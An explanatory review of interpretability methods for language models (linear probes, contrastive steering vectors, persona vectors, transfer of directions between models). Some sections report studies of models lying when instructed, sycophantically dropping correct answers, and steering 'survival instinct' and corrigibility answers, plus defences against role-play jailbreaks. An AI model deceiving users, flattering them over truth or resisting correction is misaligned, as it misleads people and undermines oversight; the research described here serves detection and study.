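# How interpretability methods for neural networks differ in level of detail and in transfer between models

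## What is a direction inside a neural network, and what is there to compare?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so no programmer knows in advance what any one of them is for. Many researchers therefore search the numbers that the network computes between input and output for directions, which are fixed patterns of numbers that go with a recognisable property, such as a plural subject or a harmful request. They can use a good direction to detect the property inside the network, or to strengthen it and watch the behaviour change. The several methods for finding directions differ in how fine a distinction they draw, and a direction from one network often fails in another.

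### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the evidence concerns language models, and most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 896 in Alibaba's small Qwen2-0.5B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each token position, a layer takes in the current vector, computes a correction, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the correction to that vector. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the vector entering layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is that layer's correction. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns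 it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Each layer adds to these numbers rather than replacing them, so a contribution from layer 5 is still present at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. This is why it makes sense to look at the middle of the network.

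### Why directions, and how many fit

Inspecting a single number in the list works badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers who studied individual neurons found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

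A direction is a vector in that same space, and it may draw on all the coordinates at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions. An early sign came from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". For transformers, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, state the hypothesis as a sum:

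h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant baseline, each v is a direction, and each α is the strength of that direction on the current input.

Elhage and colleagues argue that even a deep, nonlinear network has reason to store properties as directions, because most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication and a later layer can therefore pick up a linearly stored property in one step. Saurez and colleagues tested a related idea on a two-layer transformer trained to do modular division (given a and b, find the number c for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a on division by 97). They replaced the usual linear output stage with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%, except in training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.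 In the other runs, this toy model held usable information that had no direction. Ordinary language models end in a linear stage, which favours directions there but does not guarantee one for every concept.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of human language presumably needs far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points of a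 pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This overlap is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that a width on the order of k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one back linearly, if no more than k are active at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. They also proved that linear reading cannot work with a much smaller width. So it is at least mathematically reasonable for a dictionary to have many times more directions than the model's width, but we should expect some crosstalk between them.

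### Reading and writing

Take a toy residual stream of three numbers, with the activation h = (2, 1, 5), and suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the direction for formal tone. Its length is 1, and the baseline b is zero. To read the property, one projects the activation onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.0

The third coordinate is the largest, but it contributes nothing to the reading. To write to the direction, we add a multiple of it to the vector. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), which has a reading of 5.0. Subtracting 2v from the original vector gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has a reading of zero. This removes the formality and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. Steering means doing this addition while the model runs, so that later layers compute with the altered vector. We find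 the right amount to add by trial, and Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that the multiplier needs separate tuning for every method and model.

The best vector for reading a property from a model's activations may differ from the vector the model uses to write it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". For example, suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with the cat-writing vector is 5, which is too high because "happy" adds 3 to the first coordinate. The dot product with (1, −1) is 5 − 3 = 2, which is correct, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the vector for "happy". A vector that detects a property well can therefore work poorly for steering, and vice versa, even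 if nobody has made a mistake.

### Where one direction is not enough

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same for the months. By altering the activations, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. They count a feature as multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The days of the week cannot be split this way, though a feature combining latitude and longitude could be. The circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat plane defined by two directions.

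The points between neighbouring weekdays on such a circle appear to have little meaning of their own. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. If the gaps represented hours, moving halfway towards the next day should have shifted the model's estimate of a train's time, but the estimate shifted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. When the model was uncertain between two days, the activation lay closer to the centre, along the line to one of the days. This evidence suggests that seven directions from a common centre describe the week better than a continuous ring. However, weekdays are discrete, and the curved structures that other researchers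 have reported for numbers and colours may behave differently.

### What there is to compare

Methods differ first in where their directions come from. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods that start from a human concept and look for it in the network from methods that take the network apart and then try to name the pieces.

| Method | Where a direction comes from | What one direction stands for |
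|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A classifier trained on labelled examples | The labelled property |
| Contrastive direction | The difference between average activations on two sets of prompts | Whatever separates the two sets |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unsupervised training on many activations | A recurring pattern that still needs a name |
| Logit lens | The model's own output matrix | One token of the vocabulary |

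Methods also differ in level of detail. A probe for harmful requests gives one direction for the whole category. A sparse autoencoder might divide the same category into many narrower patterns, since it has 16,000 to 65,000 entries for small models and up to 16 million for large ones, according to Bhalla and colleagues. More detail is not always more useful, because someone has to find the right entry and label it correctly.

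Transfer to another model is easy to confuse with generalisation inside one model, where the model stays the same and the text changes. For example, a direction for harm derived from blunt requests may miss harmful requests framed as role-play. Karlekar and colleagues study failures of this kind. A direction with that weakness will still have it after transfer to any other model.

### Why raw directions do not carry over

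Suppose two models each keep two facts about a text, its sentiment s and its formality f. Model A holds them as (s, f). In model A the direction (1, 0) reads sentiment. Model B holds the same facts in some other arrangement, and its later layers fit that arrangement, so it behaves exactly like A. For a text with s = 3 and f = 1:

| Arrangement in model B | Activation | Correct sentiment direction | Reading from A's direction (1, 0) |
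|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Swapped | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | 1, the formality |
| Swapped, sentiment negated | (1, −3) | (0, −1) | 1, the formality |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (1.41, 2.83) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41, a mixture |
| Three numbers wide | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | None: the lengths do not match |

Nothing is missing from model B in any row, but the old vector points in the wrong direction. Steering with it in the swapped model would make the text more formal.

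Real transformers can compute the same function with different internal coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the example of two models that behave identically, although coordinate 17 in one equals minus coordinate 203 in the other. *QuaRot* (2024) gives the theorem that one can rotate a transformer's activations and compensate in the weights without changing the output. This works despite the normalisation step between layers, because that step divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Any rescaling constants must first be moved into the neighbouring weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to a wider model that computes the same function.

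Ordinary training produces such differences in practice. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small image network several times from scratch. Its bottleneck represents each image as two numbers, which can be plotted as a point. The coordinates changed between runs, but the distances between images stayed about the same. They also compared two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.01 between the two vectors for the same word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

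Equal width does not make two models' coordinates match. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have 1,536 coordinates, but when Sweeney used one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's, the explained variance was −0.971, which is worse than always guessing the average. A fitted linear map reached 0.467. The exception is models trained further from the same base, which kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in place.

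Vectors used to read from a model and vectors used to write to it can also need different corrections. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that probe weights and steering vectors change differently when the coordinates change, although both are lists of numbers. If model B holds sentiment at twice the scale, a steering vector must double to have the same effect, while a probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. The difference is easy to overlook because swaps, sign flips and rotations affect both in the same way.

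### Three things people call transfer

Researchers who say an interpretability tool "transfers" can mean any of three procedures, which take different amounts of work. In direct reuse, they apply a vector built in the source model to the target model unchanged. In reuse through a map, they first fit a function that converts the source model's activations into the target's, then apply that function to the vector. Fitting the map takes effort, but one map may work for many directions. Sometimes researchers reuse only the method, running the same prompts through the target model and computing a new direction there.

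Only direct reuse and reuse through a map avoid rebuilding the tool. If the recipe for finding a refusal direction succeeds in ten models, that is good evidence for the recipe and suggests that all ten models contain something similar. It doesn't show whether one model's vector would work in another.

A common score for detectors, whether carried over from another model or built in the same one, is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples caught against the share of negative examples that raise a false alarm, as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful prompts project to 3 and 2, and two harmless ones to 2.5 and 1. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC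 is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the detector separates the classes well but with the sign reversed. This would happen with A's sentiment direction if model B kept sentiment in the first coordinate but negated it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a carried direction can have a high AUC and still need a new threshold before it works as an alarm. AUC also measures only how well a direction reads a property, so a direction with a perfect score may do nothing when added to the stream.

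## What does a linear probe find?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image networks. The paper compares probes to thermometers because a probe measures one point in the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of held-out images. The error fell at almost every stage, to 31% after the last block.

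### How to train a probe

To look for truth in a language model, we collect statements, label each one true or false, and run them all through the model. From each run we save the activation at one layer and one position, such as the closing full stop. We then fit a logistic regression to most of these activations, which means finding a list of weights w and a constant b for which

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

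comes as close as possible to the labels. Here h is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Finally, we measure the probe's accuracy on statements that we left out of the fit.

The weight vector w is the probe's direction. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) has a score of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 2 and a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88. A step along w raises this probability more than an equal step in any other direction, and a step perpendicular to w doesn't change it. For a property with several values, such as part of speech, the probe has one weight vector per value.

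The held-out examples must not be near copies of the training examples. For this reason, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) keeps each pair of questions ("Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?") on the same side of the train-test split.

### The labels set the level of detail

A probe can find only the distinction in its labels. It can't divide a category more finely than the labels do or discover a property that nobody thought to look for. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) adds that researchers depend on existing labelled datasets, which often cover only English and a few properties.

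The labels can also fit more than one property. Suppose people often write the true statements in the training set and rarely write the false ones. Labeling the statements by truth or by familiarity then gives the same labels, so a probe trained on them may detect either property. We can only tell which by testing it on statements that are true but unfamiliar, or familiar but false.

### Accuracy without learning

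A probe can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a network for classifying handwritten digits before the network was trained. The probes' error was 8% at the input and 2% deeper in the network, so the random layers had made the digits easier to classify.

The probe may also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained a probe to predict these tags. Since the tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

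| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and had far more capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model stores information. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

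Belinkov notes that random tags suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Researchers now adapt the idea case by case. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

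### Decodable does not mean used

The main objection to probes is that a probe can read a property from the activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Control tasks can't show whether the model uses it, because they only test what a probe can read. To find out, we have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Belinkov reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether models use the properties that probes find. One group used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Another group removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly fitting probes and projecting out their directions. They found that removing an easily decoded property didn't always do much harm to the model's word predictions.

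The direction a probe finds depends on how we fit it. In the earlier example, the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and the best vector for reading "cat" is (1, −1). Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the classes, so it tends to find the reading vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) instead subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. If we do the same for "cat", and happy texts are equally common in both classes, the "happy" contributions cancel and the difference points along (1, 0), the direction the model writes.

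They tested directions from logistic regression and from the difference of averages on LLaMA-2 models by shifting the activations of false statements about Spanish words and checking whether the model now called them true. They also tested the reverse, from true to false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model was as confident as it is about statements that really are true. In the 13B model, with directions found using statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 (false to true) and 0.19 (true to false), against 0.77 and 0.90 for the difference of averages. Yet both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, most of the gap disappeared (0.55 and 0.99 against 0.58 and 0.89).

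*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) identifies another way to get an inert direction. Ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, doesn't penalise large weights. If a coordinate rises by just 0.01 when the property rises by 1, the regression can recover the property by giving that coordinate a weight of 100. The pattern is real, so the probe may do well on new data, but pushing activations along such directions had no effect in a toy transformer or in Llama-2-7B. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did give working directions when the researchers chose the penalty's size by its effect on the model. They could not have chosen it from decoding accuracy alone.

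A probe's direction may also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into latents. The latents that best matched the probe and those that most affected the model overlapped by only about 12%. Removing latents in the overlap flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for latents that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. So we can use an accurate probe as a detector, but we need to test it with an intervention before we treat it as an explanation of what the model does.

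### How much of the representation does a probe describe?

A readable property may take up only a small part of the activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a theorem that a wide enough network with random weights lets a linear probe read almost any smooth property of the input. They therefore propose three further tests:

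- **Reverse predictivity** swaps the probe's input and output. It measures how much of the variance in the activations we can predict from the properties. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates of equal variance, two of which hold an object's position while the rest are unrelated. An ordinary probe reads the position perfectly, but the reverse score is only 0.02.
- **Spectral concentration** measures whether the properties explain the principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most.
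- **Transfer** measures whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another.

They applied these tests to image encoders, using drawings of four people and two animals in an underwater style and a western style. The properties were the 12 position coordinates. These are the results for one version of Meta's DINOv3 and for the same network with random weights:

| Test | Trained | Random weights |
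|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe (explained variance) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity (explained variance) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Transfer to the other style (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The random network does quite well on the ordinary probe and badly on everything else. The trained network is clearly better, but the positions explain less than a fifth of its activity. Twelve properties could not explain all of a network's activity even in the best case, so the researchers also computed the highest reverse score possible for each network. Across the transformers and datasets they tested, trained encoders reached at most 53% of that maximum. A high reverse score doesn't prove that a network has learned, either. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes on a plain background, the random network scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, because position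 and size account for much of the variation in the pixels themselves.

This is a very strict standard for a language model. If a model stores thousands of features in superposition, each should explain little of the total variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based scores underrate such features. A low reverse score for truth would therefore be only weak evidence against a truth direction. The comparison with random weights and the test in a new setting seem more useful for language models, although these experiments used only image encoders.

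### Is truth one direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, these probes then classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations correctly, though the two topics have little in common apart from truth. To check whether the probes merely detected likely text, the researchers trained other probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated statements. The likelihood of the text therefore can't fully explain the truth probes' accuracy. However, all the statements were uncontroversial, so the direction the truth probes found could still represent "commonly believed" rather than "true".

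Other researchers found truth probes that failed on new topics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both results are right, because a model has some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. Using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained one probe on each of five types of statement: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, or within a work of fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own type and worked well on the other four.

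The same probes had an AUC of about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, which is little better than guessing. In one dataset, the model dropped its original answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels counted true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should fail on the second dataset, since its labels don't measure literal truth. The first failure is more worrying for lie detection, because the model had already given the answer it later abandoned.

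A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so there was a shared direction that training on one domain had failed to find. Ying and colleagues warn that the joint probe might still miss a kind of lie that wasn't in its training data. They also projected out the general directions and trained probes on what was left. These new probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that narrow truth directions exist too.

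The general directions were worse for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, domain-specific directions raised Llama-3.1-8B's odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the comparison may be unfair because the general direction also included sycophancy, which has little to do with factual recall.

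Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which truth probes would transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing the probes' weight vectors while discounting directions in which the test activations barely vary. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56). Two probes can have very different weights and still give almost the same readings if the weights differ mainly in those low-variance directions. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but if the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.0001, the corrected similarity is 0.995.

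Even perfect transfer can be misleading. The lie probe in *Rift* (2026) had an AUC of 1.000 when moved between geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the lies in all three subjects shared a prompt template, and the probe may have detected only that. A probe can also fail when the truth is still readable from the model. When a model is answering honestly, the true answer is also the answer its instructions call for, and a probe trained on such examples may fit either. When the model is instructed to lie, the two answers differ, and the probe can fall below chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

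### Fewer directions to choose from

Another way to improve transfer is to train the probe on fewer input dimensions. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, along with its default assistant. In each role, the model answered the same ten questions under two versions of the instructions. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer-14 activations over each role's answers and found the principal components of the resulting vectors. They then trained logistic-regression probes on three numbers per example, the projections onto the first three components. They did the same for sycophancy with five flattering and five critical characters.

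On five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test sets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes transferred poorly. Performance sometimes fell when training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we might expect if the discarded directions held cues specific to that dataset. Components built from both sets of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

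The results looked similar in Llama 3-8B, but some test sets are tiny. One has only 22 examples, 11 of each class, which gives 121 pairs for computing the AUC. A single badly ranked example can lower the score by 11/121, or about 0.09. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the result for any one pair of datasets.

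## How does representation engineering get a direction from contrasting prompts?

A linear probe needs labelled examples. Representation engineering creates its own by prompting a model to do something and then to do the opposite. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call the approach top-down because they start from a whole behaviour, such as honesty, and look for a matching pattern in the full activation, without first working out what individual neurons do.

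### From paired prompts to a vector

To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues gave a chat model true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The words after the instruction were the same in both runs. They recorded the activation at each token of the statement and subtracted the dishonest run from the honest one:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

There are two common ways to turn these differences into one direction. The difference of means simply averages them:

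v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the line along which the differences are largest. It picks the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(v · d₁)² + (v · d₂)² + … + (v · dₙ)²

Standard PCA first subtracts the average, which would remove what the differences have in common. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference, which keeps the average near zero over many pairs. The sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary, so they need a few more examples to learn which end corresponds to "honest".

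Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks honesty and the second tracks formality, which we don't care about:

| | Honest run | Dishonest run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Statement 2 | (3, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 4) |

The difference of means is (2, 2), an even mixture of honesty and formality. The PCA direction is (0.45, 0.89), which leans further towards formality because squaring gives long differences extra weight. Adding a third pair with the difference (2, −4) changes the mean to (2, 0), which is pure honesty, and the PCA direction to (0.21, −0.98), which is almost pure formality. Averaging cancels an unwanted difference whose sign changes between pairs, but PCA picks the direction along which the differences vary most.

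Zou and colleagues saw this problem with only a handful of examples, when a small fraction of runs did much worse than the rest because the first component had captured some superficial feature. They also compared several recipes on "utility", meaning how desirable a situation is. The difference of means did best overall at classifying situations, steering the model, and lowering its accuracy when they removed the direction. Logistic regression classified best but hardly changed the model's behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses it with about 50 pairs per behaviour.

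### Layer, strength and position

Steering a model with such a vector requires choosing the layer, the strength and the token positions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) studied these choices in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using vectors built from multiple-choice questions. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the two copies' activations at that final letter. Activations always differ between A and B, so the answer that shows the behaviour must be A about as often as B for this difference to cancel out.

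They tried every layer. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. The layer-13 vector also worked when they added it at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. These are the average probabilities that the 13B model gave to the answer showing the behaviour:

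| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes from developers) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most behaviours changed as intended, but sycophancy fell slightly even when the researchers added its vector. At this strength, steering had only small side effects on general knowledge. The average probability of a correct answer on 570 questions was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Larger multipliers made free-form answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the researchers limited the strength.

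A fixed vector pushes every input the same way. Zou and colleagues also computed a separate difference for each input by running it under both instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the fixed honesty vector raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from 35.9% to 42.4%. The per-input differences raised it to 54.0% but required more than three times the computation.

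### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One prompt brings out a trait, such as evil, and another suppresses it. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail either test. For each prompt, they average the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers, then subtract one average from the other. They express steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length so that it is comparable between versions of a model. If that length is 50, a strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 5.

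Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the default character chat models play. They prompted three models to act as 275 characters, from reviewers to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers per character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the characters. The first principal component of the character vectors pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity to the axis above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction because the first component may not represent the same thing in another model.

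Qwen 3 32B, when steered away from the assistant and told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The models also drifted along the axis without steering, mostly in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used a conditional form of steering called activation capping:

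h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest reading they allow. If τ is 2, an activation with a reading of 0.5 has 1.5v added to it, and one with a reading of 3 stays the same. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so results may be somewhat worse on other tests.

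### One direction for a whole behaviour

These methods give one direction per behaviour, which is a coarse level of detail. A reading on the Assistant Axis, for example, can't separate the "angel" and "demon" characters. Lu and colleagues found that both lie about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives harmful answers more often.

The prompts also determine which version of a behaviour the vector represents. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues classified the motives in the "evil" answers used to build their vectors, they found little harm from wounded pride or moral conviction, partly because the prompts seldom called for it. They then built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three kinds made the model more evil, by 10 to 13 points out of 100 on average, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. The vector also depends on the language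 used. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), assistant vectors from high-resource languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.918 with the English one, compared with 0.713 for low-resource languages.

Anything else that differs consistently between the two sets of prompts also ends up in the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format as common examples, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds topic and writing style. When researchers subtract a model's activations on failures from its activations on successes, and most failures belong to one class, the vector mainly encodes a preference for the other class's label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found this problem on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another,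 and using PCA instead of the mean did not help.

Detectors have a similar problem. Zou and colleagues' lie detector also responded when a model was only discussing the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each question, they measured whether steering raised the model's score for the answer showing the target behaviour relative to its score for the other answer. Steering raised this relative score on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

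They also built vectors from the same questions with seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer letter. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly worked best. More data would probably not have helped much, since different samples of 200 to 500 examples in one format gave almost identical vectors (cosine similarity above 0.99).

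Steering was more reliable on datasets where the individual differences dᵢ pointed in similar directions and where the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is often too simple for how the model represents the behaviour. Braun tested only one fairly old model, using multiple-choice questions. However, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) compared several models and also found that success depended mostly on the dataset.

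### A direction for correct answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used the difference of means to choose answers instead of steering. They took 50 questions with known answers and ran the model on each question followed by each possible answer. For each question, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the correct one, and then averaged over the questions:

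d = average of [h(Q, correct) − average of h(Q, wrong)]

They scaled each activation to length 1 beforehand and used a layer 56% to 70% of the way through the model. To answer a new question, they projected each option's activation onto d and picked the option with the highest value. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 61.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.0% when they picked the option the model gave the highest probability. Across five models, a direction computed from TruthfulQA's own questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 29–40% to 72–81%.

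The result depended on the choice of contrast. When the vector was made by subtracting the activation for a question with no answer, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 35.1% in the same Qwen model. That vector mostly encoded the presence of an answer. The individual differences behind it agreed far more closely than those between correct and wrong answers, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 49 against 9. So although agreement between differences predicted successful steering in Braun and colleagues' tests, it doesn't guarantee that a vector represents the intended property.

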